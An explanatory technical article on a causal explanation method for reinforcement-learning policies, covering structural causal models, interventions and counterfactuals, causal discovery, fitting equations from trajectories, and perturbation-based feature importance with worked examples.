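# Measuring which state features drive a reinforcement-learning policy by intervening on a learned structural causal model

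## What the method measures and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and ends up in a new situation. Over many rounds, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from its weights why it picked one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices.

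*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) presents one method in that field. Its running example is a policy that decides each day how much water to give a crop, based on humidity, crop weight and radiation. Suppose the policy irrigates more today and a farmer wants to know why. The method produces an importance vector, a list with one number per measurement. In the paper's example, the vector is [0.8, 0.1, 0.1], which means that humidity has an impact of 0.8 on today's decision, and crop weight and radiation have 0.1 each. These numbers illustrate the format and do not come from a simulation.

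A large entry means that a small change in that measurement would have changed the action a lot. The entries are absolute values, so you can't tell from the 0.8 whether drier or wetter conditions would have led to more water. These entries happen to sum to one, but they don't have to.

### States, policies and Q-values

A state is the set of named numbers that describes the situation to the policy, and each of those numbers is a state feature. In one state from the irrigation simulation, the policy receives a humidity of 0.12, a crop weight of 0.44 and a radiation of 0.70, and it releases 0.67 units of water. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) distinguishes deterministic policies, which have one fixed action per state, from stochastic policies, which give each action a probability.

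The standard setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only through its effect on the current state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of records that each contain a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. For the crop, one record would contain today's measurements, the water released, the reward and tomorrow's measurements.

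A Q-value is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards discounted. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later and as 8.1 if it arrives two steps later. Q-values are useful for explanation because a small change in the state can make the policy's chosen action much less valuable without changing which action it chooses.

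### Structural causal models

The features in a state affect one another. In the irrigation problem, humidity influences crop weight, and crop weight influences how much the policy waters. Humidity therefore affects the decision both directly and through crop weight. Changing the humidity reading while holding the others fixed measures only the direct effect. Wang and colleagues want to measure both effects together, so they need a model of how the features respond to each other.

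The model they use is a structural causal model (SCM), a set of equations with one equation for each variable:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Vᵢ is the variable, say crop weight. Paᵢ is its parents, the variables in the model that directly cause it. Uᵢ is its exogenous noise, the part of Vᵢ that the modelled causes do not determine, and fᵢ is the function that computes Vᵢ from Paᵢ and Uᵢ. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a causal graph. Wang and colleagues call this graph a "skeleton", which includes the arrows but not the functions. Elsewhere in the causal literature, a skeleton often has no arrowheads.

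Uᵢ covers hidden features and the randomness of a stochastic policy as well as measurement jitter, so "noise" is a slightly misleading name for it. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) include a probability distribution over the noise terms in their formal definition of a structural causal model. This distribution and the equations together determine the probabilities of all the other variables. They also write a small Markov decision process for a shop's inventory in this form, with one equation each for the stock level, the manager's order and the profit.

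### Conditioning, intervention and counterfactual

An SCM can answer three sorts of question that ordinary language tends to blur. A toy model with two variables is enough to separate them (the numbers are invented for the purpose and come from no source). Crop weight C is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Noise U is 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently of C. The policy releases water I = 2C + U. That makes four kinds of day, all equally common:

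| Crop weight C | Noise U | Water I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

Conditioning means selecting the days on which something happened. On days with 6 units of water, the crop weight is always 2, so seeing that amount of water is enough to know the crop weight.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes, which removes the arrows into it in the causal graph. For example, do(I = 6) sets the water to 6 regardless of the policy. The crop weight is still 1 or 2 with equal odds, because watering does not affect today's crop weight. Intervening on the crop weight does change the water, which under do(C = 2) is 4 or 6, and 5 on average.

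A counterfactual is about one particular day. Today the crop weighed 1 and the policy released 4 units of water. To find how much it would have released if the crop had weighed 2, we first solve 4 = 2·1 + U for today's noise, which gives U = 2. We then keep that noise and set the crop weight C to 2, which gives 2·2 + 2 = 6 units. On a day when the crop weighed 1 but the policy released only 2 units, the noise was 0, so the answer is 4 units.

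In this toy example, selecting the days with C = 2 gives an average of 5, the same as do(C = 2), because nothing drives both the crop weight and the noise. A shared cause can make the two averages differ. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where doctors give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of patients, who are too old to recover under either treatment. None of the patients who received treatment 0 recover, but 40% would recover if everyone received it, and it is the better of the two treatments. Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish seeing, doing and imagining, and place explanation under imagining. In their driving example, "What if I brake hard?" is a question about an intervention, while "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" needs a counterfactual.

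The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) computes a counterfactual in three steps: abduction (update the noise from what happened), action (apply the intervention) and prediction (run the equations with the updated noise). Wang and colleagues combine the last two steps. They first recover the noise, then set the feature to its new value and rerun the equations.

### Why an intervention alone is not enough

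The method has to explain one decision in one state. Wang and colleagues argue that an intervention by itself cannot do this, because it gives an average over the noise, which describes a population of days. In the toy example, today's water was 4 and the average under do(C = 2) is 5. Subtracting gives an effect of 1, but the change for this day is 2. On the day with 2 units of water, the same subtraction gives 3. Both results mix the effect of the crop with that day's noise.

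Subtracting the average of 3 under do(C = 1) from the average of 5 under do(C = 2) gives 2, the right answer for both days. Comparing averages works whenever the noise is additive and the feature acts on the action through a single equation, because the noise then cancels. It does not cancel when the feature acts through another feature that feeds into a nonlinear policy.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that crop weight equals humidity plus noise, and the policy releases an amount of water equal to the square of the crop weight. Humidity is 1 on two days. On the first, the noise is 0, so the crop weighs 1, and raising humidity to 2 would increase the water from 1 to 4, a change of 3. On the second, the noise is 2, so the crop weighs 3, and the same rise in humidity would increase the water from 9 to 16, a change of 7. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the average effect is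 5, which is wrong for both. Wang and colleagues work through an example with the same squared term, and the importance of the upstream feature there also depends on the recovered noise.

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* points out that two models can have identical graphs and behave identically under every intervention, yet give different counterfactual answers. For example, one policy might flip a coin each day to decide whether to water, regardless of the crop's weight. Another might flip a coin to choose between "water only heavy crops" and "water only light crops". Both policies water a crop of any weight half the time, so no experiment that sets the crop weight and counts the waterings can tell them apart. But if today's crop had been heavy instead of light, the first policy would have made the same decision, while the second would have made the opposite one.

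Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by assuming that each variable equals a function of its parents plus a noise term. Subtracting the function's value from the variable then recovers the noise exactly. The counterfactual answers depend on this additive-noise assumption, which a good fit to the data does not by itself establish.

### The inputs and the two steps

The method needs four things:

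- the policy, which may be a bad one, since nothing in the method requires it to be optimal;
- its Q-function, which returns the Q-value of any action in any state;
- a set of trajectories recorded while the policy was running;
- the causal graph, from background knowledge or from an algorithm that infers causal structure from data.

The functions in the SCM are not given, so the first step is to estimate them from the trajectories. For each variable, a regression model learns to predict the variable from its parents, and the prediction error is treated as noise. The action is modeled the same way, with every state feature as a parent. Although the policy is already available, the fitted equation for the action is a surrogate, a model that imitates the policy. Where the imitation is poor, the importance vector will also be inaccurate.

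The second step intervenes in the fitted model. For a given state, the method recovers the noise terms, changes one feature slightly, lets the features downstream of it respond, and recomputes the action. The feature's entry in the importance vector is the size of the change in the action relative to the size of the change in the feature. The method then restores the original state and repeats the process for the next feature. These interventions happen inside the model, so they don't require changing the humidity in a real greenhouse.

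*Causal explanation for reinforcement learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, published in *Applied Intelligence*, keeps the same inputs and two steps.

### From saliency maps to an action with its own equation

Researchers were changing a network's input and measuring the effect on its output before this method existed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) blurred a small patch of a video game screen and measured how much the network's raw action scores changed. They repeated this across the image to make a saliency map, which shows the regions that most affected the scores. One agent they studied beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time. They found that while the agent lined up its winning shot, the network's output depended on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded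 that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent, which they could not have established by watching it play.

Wang and colleagues object that such methods are "associational" and limited to a single time step. The label "associational" seems a bit harsh, because blurring a patch is itself an intervention on the network's input.

[Correction: the last sentence came out garbled. It should read: "The label is a bit harsh, since blurring a patch is itself an intervention on the network's input."]

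The blur does not account for how the rest of the state would respond. That may not matter much in a game frame, but it does for humidity and crop weight.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) introduced a causal model for explaining reinforcement-learning agents in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They used a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. In their action influence model, each arrow of the causal graph belongs to an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that can affect it. They drew the graph by hand and fitted the equations by regression. They also tested their explanations on 120 people.

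An explanation in this model follows the arrows forward from the action to the reward. If a player asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, the explanation is that it did so to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. This explains the purpose of the action but not how strongly each feature influenced the agent's choice. Actions in this model only label arrows and have no equations, so their values can't be recomputed when a feature changes.

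Wang and colleagues made the action a vertex, with arrows running into it from the state features. They compare this design with Madumal and colleagues' action influence model on the irrigation problem. The action influence model yields a chain from water to crop weight to crop yield, meaning that the agent waters now to make the crop heavier and the harvest larger. The chain identifies crop weight as relevant but does not quantify its importance, and it omits humidity and radiation. The importance vector has entries for crop weight, humidity and radiation, but it does not explain why the agent waters, so the chain is more useful to someone who wants to know what the agent is aiming at.

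Later work has mostly changed the graph or what is being explained. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) say that Yu and colleagues (2023) learned the action influence graph from data and extended it to continuous actions. They also argue that tying arrows to actions works poorly in games with many units, where an arrow from attacking units to the enemy base is always present and adds little to what a spectator can see. Their graphs instead connect high-level quantities such as unit counts. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) perturb the policy's actions during execution and model the effect on total reward to explain why a policy succeeds or fails overall.

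Fairly few methods explain single actions in terms of named state features. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and counted 90 works that explain individual actions and 176 that explain whole policies. Most of the feature-importance methods among those 90 use saliency maps, which require the state to be an image.

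## Building the causal model from recorded trajectories

The model starts as a graph. Each vertex stands for one variable at one time step, so yesterday's humidity and today's humidity are separate vertices. Wang and colleagues connect them with three kinds of arrow:

- Intra-state arrows connect features at the same time step, for example today's humidity to today's crop weight.
- Policy-defined arrows run from the features to the action at the same step. Every state feature gets one, even if the policy ignores it.
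- Transition-defined arrows run from one step to the next, for example from today's crop weight to tomorrow's. They describe how the environment changes.

Someone has to supply the intra-state and transition arrows. The policy arrows can simply run from every feature the policy receives to the action, because the policy can't react to anything else. Unneeded arrows usually do little harm. If the policy ignores radiation, a regression with enough data will give radiation almost no weight. But if two features always move together in the trajectories, the regression can't show which of them the policy uses.

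The graph may also contain variables that the policy never sees. In the irrigation problem, precipitation has no arrow to the water, but it changes the humidity, so the method can still compute its importance.

The order of events determines the direction of most arrows in the causal graph. Tomorrow's crop weight can't affect today's watering, and the policy receives the features before it acts. The direction is uncertain only for arrows between features in the same time step.

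### Arrows within a time step

Wang and colleagues accept that no feature in a Markov decision process affects another at the same step, but they argue that arrows between same-step features become necessary once you start changing features. In one of their test problems, a car has to stop at an obstacle, and its state includes both the distance from the start and the distance to the end. Suppose the track is 100 meters long (an invented length) and the car has covered 60 meters, with 40 left. If you change the 60 to 70 and leave the 40 alone, the two distances add up to 110 meters. The policy never encounters that state, so its response there is little evidence of how it drives on the real track. With an arrow from the distance covered to the distance left, the 40 becomes 30 and the state stays possible.

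This is a good reason to respect the constraint, but a weak one for calling the arrow causal. The distance covered and the distance left add up to the length of the track, so each predicts the other perfectly, and data can't determine which way the arrow should point. Wang and colleagues argue that the distance covered is the cause and the measured distance left is its effect. The choice matters because their policy uses only the distance left. With their arrow, the distance covered is exactly as important as the distance left, but if the arrow is reversed, the distance covered has zero importance.

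Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, leave out same-step arrows because they assume that the variables of the next state are independent of one another given the current state and action. The irrigation graph breaks this assumption because each step is a day, which is long enough for rain to raise humidity and for humidity to affect crop weight. These variables therefore remain linked even if you know everything about yesterday. With hourly readings, the same influences could appear as arrows from one hour to the next, and the same-step arrows might not be needed.

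### Drawing the graph or discovering it

Wang and colleagues specify the causal graph themselves in their experiments. They also list three families of causal discovery algorithms for inferring the graph from data, which rely on different assumptions.

The PC algorithm is the classic constraint-based method, which means it uses tests of conditional independence. It removes the link between two variables if holding some other variables fixed makes them independent. For example, if humidity affects the water only through crop weight, then humidity predicts the water overall but not among days with the same crop weight, so the algorithm removes the direct link. Next it looks for variables with two causes that aren't linked to each other. Such causes can be unrelated overall but related among days on which their common effect has the same value. The algorithm uses this pattern to point both arrows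 toward the common effect.

Many other edges stay undirected. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, gives the example of a chain, X → Y → W, with linear relationships and Gaussian noise. The graphs X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W fit the same data equally well, however much data is collected. But in X → Y → W, raising X by one unit raises W by bc, where b and c are the coefficients of the first and second arrows, while in the other two graphs it has no effect on W.

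PC also requires that every common cause be recorded and that effects not cancel out. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, construct a case in which X affects Z both directly and through Y, and the two effects cancel, so X and Z look unrelated. Good control tends to produce this kind of cancellation. Suppose a crop's growth equals the humidity plus the water, and the policy always releases 10 minus the humidity (again, invented numbers). Growth is then 10 every day, and a test finds no link between humidity and growth. The policy in the irrigation simulation similarly subtracts 0.4 times the humidity before setting the water.

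The choice of test also matters. Ni notes that partial correlations suit Gaussian data, contingency tables suit categorical data, and kernel tests suit nonlinear relationships between continuous variables. A lunar lander's state includes both continuous speeds and binary leg contacts, so none of these tests is an obvious fit.

LiNGAM can determine the direction of arrows that PC leaves undirected. It assumes linear relationships and non-Gaussian noise. Suppose X is −1 or 1, and Y equals X plus a noise term N, which is also −1 or 1. All four combinations of X and N are equally common.

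| X | N | Y | Residual when X predicts Y | Residual when Y predicts X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Predicting Y from X leaves a residual of 1 or −1 with equal odds, whatever X is. The best line for predicting X from Y is X = Y/2. Its residual depends on Y, since it is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0. Only the first residual is independent of its predictor, which shows that X causes Y. A correlation test could not detect this difference because, as Ni points out, least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor even in the wrong direction. With Gaussian noise, both residuals would be independent of their predictors, so comparing them could not identify the causal direction.

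Additive-noise methods make the same comparison with nonlinear functions, which can reveal the causal direction even if the noise is Gaussian. Peters and colleagues prove that the whole graph can be identified from such a model under mild conditions. Their algorithm, RESIT, regresses each variable on all the others and looks for one whose residual is independent of them. That variable causes none of the others, so the algorithm sets it aside and repeats the search on the rest.

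The comparison can also be inconclusive. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2009) lists four possible results for a pair of variables, two of which leave the direction undecided because the model fits in both directions or in neither. In experiments reported in *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (2021), RESIT failed when the noise was very small or very large. Some models became unidentifiable once the noise was twice as large as the variation in the cause, while others tolerated a hundred times as much. The failure at low noise is a problem for control tasks because many simulators are nearly deterministic.

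Most causal discovery methods assume independent samples, but each step of a trajectory depends on the one before, as the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out. The survey recommends starting from domain knowledge and using causal discovery cautiously.

Drawing the causal graph by hand seems right for a policy with a handful of named features. Time order already determines the direction of most arrows, and the remaining ones often come from near-exact relationships, where residual tests are weakest. Causal discovery is more useful for checking a graph that someone has drawn. *Kernel-based independence tests for causal structure learning on functional data* (2023) describes a suitable procedure, which fits the equations of a candidate graph and then tests whether all the residuals are jointly independent. If they aren't, at least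 one of the arrows, the equations or the assumption of additive noise is wrong.

### Learning the graph from transitions

Yu and colleagues learn their graph from data. Its inputs are the current features and the action, and its outputs are the next features and outcomes such as whether a lander crashed. An arrow connects an input to an output if the two are still dependent given all the other inputs.

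Yu and colleagues condition on the other inputs because the policy creates correlations. If the policy fires an engine whenever the lander tilts, the tilt will predict everything the engine changes, even where the tilt has no effect of its own. Comparing cases with the same action removes this false link. They prove that, under their assumptions, the rule finds the right arrows, and that the arrows don't depend on which policy collected the data.

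The proof doesn't cover limited samples, though. Yu and colleagues recorded 150,000 samples from a trained lunar lander policy with some added noise, and they found no causes for the variable that records whether the lander is at rest. In a task based on StarCraft II, where the agent has to produce as many marines as possible in 15 minutes, they found no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money. Workers collect the minerals, so that arrow should exist. They attribute both gaps to a lack of suitable data, but they also conclude that coming to rest was not an important consideration for the lander's policy. That conclusion is weakly supported, because a lack of suitable data could produce the same gap even if coming to rest mattered a great deal. Randomly perturbing the actions, as Kekić and colleagues do, would give a test more varied data.

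The number of arrows also depends on a threshold in the tests. Yu and colleagues set it to 0.05 for the lander and 0.15 for the marines. A smaller threshold leaves fewer arrows, which makes the graph easier to read but the predictions less accurate.

Each output then gets its own neural network, which receives only that output's parents. The network turns each parent feature into a vector and adds the vectors up, together with one for the action. The weight of feature i in this sum is

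αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q))

Here q is a vector that the network computes from the action, kᵢ is a trained vector for feature i, and the sum runs over the parent features. The action's vector gets the weight 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)). For example, if two parent features have exponentials of 1 and 2, they get weights of 0.25 and 0.5, and the action gets 0.25. A final layer turns the weighted sum of the vectors into the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the mean and variance of tomorrow's value.

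The vectors kᵢ don't change after training, so the weights depend only on the action. They indicate which features influence an outcome under that action, but they can't replace the graph. In an environment with deliberate spurious correlations, Yu and colleagues' model recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for attention weights alone, with every input connected to every output. In the marine task, using the weights alone led to explanations such as the number of supply depots growing naturally with time.

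Conditional independence tests get slow as the number of variables grows, so Zhang and colleagues fit regression trees to pairs of variables instead. The model of Yu and colleagues has no equation for the action, which is only an input. It can be used to explain an action's effects, but you would have to add that equation to compute an importance vector.

### What a wrong arrow does to the result

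In an invented linear example, most of humidity's effect on how much water the policy releases depends on the arrow from humidity to crop weight. Humidity H and a noise term U are independent, and both have variance 1. Crop weight is C = 2H + U, and the policy releases an amount of water I = H + 3C. Raising humidity by 1 adds 1 unit of water directly and 2·3 = 6 units through crop weight, for a total of 7.

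| Graph | Importance of humidity | Importance of crop weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct arrow, H → C | 7 | 3 |
| No arrow between H and C | 1 | 3 |
| Reversed arrow, C → H | 1 | 3.4 |

The equation for the water is the same in all three rows. Without the arrow, humidity loses its indirect effect and drops from first place to second. With the arrow reversed, humidity loses the same effect, and crop weight gains an indirect effect that it shouldn't have. The 3.4 comes from regressing humidity on crop weight, which gives a slope of 2/5 = 0.4, and the policy adds one unit of water per unit of humidity. If the noise is Gaussian, the correct graph and the reversed graph fit the trajectories equally well, so the mistake can't be detected from the quality of the fit.

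An extra arrow is usually less harmful than a missing one. If it points forward in the causal order and the graph includes all the common causes, the regression gives it a coefficient near zero. But if an unrecorded variable affects both features the arrow connects, their noise terms are correlated. The equation that predicts one feature from the other is then biased, and the importance vector includes their correlation as if it were an effect. If the unrecorded variable affects only one feature, that feature's noise term can absorb it.

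### Fitting one equation per vertex

Once the graph is fixed, each variable gets its own regression, with additive noise:

Vᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ) + Uᵢ

For crop weight, each training example contains one day's crop weight as the target and the values of its parents as the inputs.

The irrigation simulator shows what this involves. It computes the new crop weight by adding this amount to the previous one:

0.07 · (1 − (0.4·humidity + 0.6·water − radiation²)²) + 0.03·ε

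ε is a random number between 0 and 1 representing unrecorded influences such as carbon dioxide or temperature. Suppose the previous weight was 0.400, humidity and water are both 0.5, radiation is 0.7 and ε is 0.7 (the readings are invented). The new weight is 0.400 + 0.070 + 0.021 = 0.491. Because ε is not an input to the regression, even a perfect fit includes only its average contribution of 0.015 and predicts 0.485. The residual of 0.006 serves as that day's noise. To estimate what the crop would have weighed at a humidity of 0.9 with the same water, we add this residual to the regression's new prediction of 0.483, which gives 0.489.

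A fitted regression has some error, so the residual contains that error as well as the noise. The method can't separate the two, so it carries both over to the counterfactual. The regression error cancels out if it is the same before and after the change in humidity, but any difference affects the importance vector.

The experiments of Wang and colleagues used the following set-ups:

| Task | Trajectories | Samples | Regression |
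| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irrigation | 1,000 | 10,000 | Neural network |
| Blackjack | 50,000 | about 76,000 | Neural network |
| Lunar lander | 100 | about 25,000 | Linear |

Both neural networks have three fully connected layers of width four. Wang and colleagues trained them for 50 epochs with the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵. They also used linear regression for the car, but they don't report how many trajectories they recorded for it.

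With three inputs, three layers and a single output on top, each network has only 61 weights and biases. The learning rate is also low, and Adam typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. Wang and colleagues don't report a batch size, but with 64 samples per update, a common choice, the irrigation network would get about 7,850 updates and each weight could move by roughly 0.24 in total. That may not be enough to fit a curved function. Smaller batches would allow more updates and make this less of a concern.

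Wang and colleagues report no error on trajectories held out from training for any of their tasks, so readers can't tell how well the fitted equations match the simulators. This is a serious gap, because every entry in the importance vector depends on those equations. The test set should consist of whole trajectories. Neighboring steps of a lunar landing are nearly identical, so a random split of the 25,000 samples would put near-copies of the test data into the training set.

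da Costa Cunha and colleagues do report the fit of their own explanatory model, which they call ExplainableSCM. It is a single dense network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The fit has an R² of 0.999 on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and 0.988 on a lunar lander. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction. These figures are less impressive than they look, because little changes between two steps of such a simulator, and predicting no change at all would already score well. The error in the predicted change would be more informative. ExplainableSCM also measures how each feature influences the next state, so its importance scores don't explain the choice of action.

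### Fitting the action or asking the policy

The surrogate for the policy consists of a fitted function fₐ and a noise term uₐ. Let s be the recorded state and s′ the state after one feature has changed and the others have responded. The change in the action is

(fₐ(s′) + uₐ) − (fₐ(s) + uₐ) = fₐ(s′) − fₐ(s)

The noise term cancels, so adding the same amount to all the surrogate's predictions doesn't affect the result. But the surrogate must respond to a change in the features as the policy does, and a small prediction error doesn't guarantee that. A surrogate that is never off by more than 0.01 could still be 0.01 too low before the change and 0.01 too high after it, which adds 0.02 to the predicted change in the action. If the feature moved by 0.1, the error in its importance is 0.2.

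A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so if the recorded features include all of the policy's inputs, any residual uₐ is the surrogate's error rather than noise.

The alternative is to skip fₐ and give s′ to the real policy. The learned equations then only predict how the features respond to one another, and the policy's response is exact. If the policy is stochastic, you can compare its action probabilities in the two states, or keep the random draw fixed and check whether the action changes. The method already assumes access to the policy, so there is little reason to train a surrogate for it. A surrogate makes sense if you only have a log of decisions, for example from a human operator or a system you can't run.

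Zhang and colleagues describe their learned causal models as surrogates that should match the policy's behavior over the collected trajectories, and they don't claim to recover the computations inside the network. Conclusions from fₐ are limited in the same way, particularly when a perturbation leads to a state that the policy rarely visited.

### Why a linear equation cannot explain changing importance

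The choice between surrogate and policy has a visible consequence when the regression is linear. Suppose the fitted action is

A = b₀ + b₁S₁ + … + bₘSₘ + Uₐ

Raise feature i by δ. Feature j responds by some multiple of δ, which we can call tⱼᵢδ, with tᵢᵢ = 1 for the feature itself. If the equations for the features are linear too, each tⱼᵢ is a constant that depends only on their coefficients. The action changes by δ·Σⱼ bⱼtⱼᵢ. Dividing by δ and taking the absolute value gives the importance of feature i:

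wᵢ = |Σⱼ bⱼtⱼᵢ|

The formula contains neither the state nor the noise, so a feature has the same importance at every step of every trajectory. In the example with humidity and crop weight, the importance of humidity is 7 on both wet and dry days. If the equations for the features are nonlinear, tⱼᵢ can vary with the state, but the direct effect bᵢ is still constant.

Wang and colleagues used linear regression for both the car and the lunar lander, but the importance values change over time. For the car, the values are zero for most of the drive and peak between steps 303 and 322, when the car switches from accelerating to braking. For the lander, they rise and fall over three phases of the landing. A model whose equations are all linear, including the one for the action, can't produce either pattern. Rounding the model's output to the nearest permitted action would create jumps, but they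 don't mention any rounding.

The most plausible explanation for the variation in the curves is that Wang and colleagues used linear regression only for the features and took the action from the real policy. For the lander, the variation could also come from the Q-function, which is a neural network. They don't specify whether the lander's curves measure changes in the action or in the Q-value. Anyone who tries to reproduce these curves with a linear equation for the action will get flat lines.

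### When the noise is not additive

Subtraction recovers the noise only if the noise is additive. Blackjack's noise, for instance, is not additive because the same card can change two hands by different amounts. Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to handle non-additive noise but test neither.

When several noise values are consistent with the recorded action, one option is to average over them. As an invented example, suppose the action is A = |S + U|, the feature S is 1 and the recorded action is 3. The noise U must have been 2 or −4. If S had been 2, the action would have been 4 in the first case and 2 in the second. Wang and colleagues put the expected counterfactual action into their formula. If both noise values are equally likely, that expectation is 3, which equals the actual action, so the importance is zero. But the action would have changed by 1 in either case. Taking the absolute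 change for each noise value before averaging gives an importance of 1, which better describes what the feature does.

The other option is a bidirectional conditional GAN. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, learns to turn random numbers into realistic data. "Conditional" means that it also receives the values of the parents, and "bidirectional" means that a second network learns to work backwards from an observed value to the random numbers behind it. Those numbers then serve as the noise. This allows for more complicated noise, but it gives up the assumption that made the counterfactual unique. Two generators can fit the data equally well and still give different counterfactuals for a particular day, like the two coin-flipping irrigation policies.

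### Reporting uncertainty

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect model biases the importance vector, and they suggest reporting a confidence level with each score. To do this, they want to separate the randomness of the environment from uncertainty in the model, which more data could reduce. They describe this as ongoing work.

You can estimate the uncertainty due to limited data by fitting the model several times. Each time, you draw a new set of trajectories at random from the recorded ones, with repeats allowed, refit all the equations and recompute the importance vector. If five refits put the importance of humidity at 0.78, 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.82, the limited data have little effect on that estimate. If they range from 0.1 to 1.5, the ranking of the features is unreliable. Yu and colleagues train a five-model ensemble of this kind, but they use it to help train a policy,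 not to put error bars on explanations.

Refitting the model doesn't show whether the graph is wrong, because every refit uses the same arrows. In the example with the reversed arrow, all five refits would put the importance of humidity at 1, when the correct value is 7. da Costa Cunha and colleagues recommend reporting bounds when the data can't determine an effect. Similarly, if the trajectories are compatible with both directions of the arrow, the result for humidity should include both values, 7 or 1 depending on the direction.

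## Perturbing one feature and computing its effect on the action

Once every variable has a fitted equation, computing the importance vector needs no further training. For a recorded state s and action a, the importance of feature i takes five steps:

1. Recover the noise. For each variable, subtract the value its equation predicts from the recorded value. Do the same for the action.
2. Set feature i to sᵢ + δ, where δ is a small number called the perturbation size, and ignore the feature's own equation.
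3. Recompute the feature's descendants, the variables it affects directly or through others. Work down the arrows and add each variable's recovered noise to its new prediction. All other variables keep their recorded values.
4. Recompute the action from the new state and add its recovered noise.
5. Take the absolute difference between the new action and the recorded one, and divide it by δ.

As a formula, this is

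wᵢ = |A(do(Sᵢ = sᵢ + δ), u) − a| / δ

Here u is the set of recovered noise terms, and A(…) is the counterfactual action. If the action is a list of numbers, the vertical bars are a vector norm, which measures the overall size of the change. Wang and colleagues call the result action-based importance. They also define a version based on the change in the Q-value, which helps when actions are discrete.

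In their simulations, they run the calculation with both δ and −δ and average the two scores. The denominator has to be |δ|, because dividing by a negative δ would make one of the scores negative. A state with eight features requires 16 perturbed runs.

When noise is additive, a descendant's new value equals its recorded value plus the change in its equation's prediction, so there is no need to store the noise.

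### The saliency formula

Saliency changes the same feature by the same amount but leaves every other feature at its recorded value:

salᵢ = |A(s₁, …, sᵢ + δ, …, sₘ) − a| / δ

This is the size of the direct effect, while wᵢ is the size of the total effect.

The formula above differs from the saliency-map method of Greydanus and colleagues, although Wang and colleagues treat them as the same. Greydanus and colleagues took half the sum of the squared changes in the network's logits (its raw scores for all the actions) and did not divide by the size of the perturbation. Suppose a blur changes the logits of two actions from 2 and 1 to 1.6 and 1.2 (invented numbers). Their score is ½(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.1, but the formula above gives zero because the agent still prefers the same action.

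The sensitivity measure in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial compressed-air systems, is a closer match. It is the absolute gradient of the policy's output with respect to each input, averaged over many states. For a smooth policy, the saliency formula approaches that gradient as δ shrinks to zero.

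According to Wang and colleagues, importance and saliency are equal if the feature is not a parent of any other feature, the policy is deterministic and there are no exogenous variables. These conditions are stricter than necessary. In their own worked example, both formulas give the same score for each of two features, even though every equation has a noise term. With additive noise, importance and saliency are equal whenever the feature has no descendants among the policy's inputs and both calculations keep the action's noise fixed.

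A stochastic policy can distort the saliency if it makes a new random draw for the perturbed state. The actions before and after the perturbation then differ partly by chance, and dividing by δ magnifies that difference. If the draws differ by 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the saliency can be off by 2.

### A worked example with three features

Wang and colleagues compare the two formulas on a problem with a single time step. It has three state features and a variable V that affects the third feature but is not an input to the policy:

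- S₁ = U₁
- S₂ = c₁₂S₁ + U₂
- V = Uᵥ
- S₃ = cₚV + U₃
- A = c₁S₁ + c₂S₂² + c₃S₃ + Uₐ

They call this a linear model, but the equation for the action squares S₂. Their table of results also contains the terms that a square produces, so the mistake is in the word "linear". The example needs the square because without it the importance of S₁ would be the same in every state, |c₁ + c₂c₁₂|.

For their sensitivity analysis, Wang and colleagues set c₁ = 1, c₂ = −2, c₃ = 3, c₁₂ = 2 and cₚ = −1. The noise values are U₁ = 0.50, U₂ = −0.14, U₃ = 0.65, Uᵥ = 1.52 and Uₐ = −0.23, which give the state s₁ = 0.50, s₂ = 0.86 and s₃ = −0.88.

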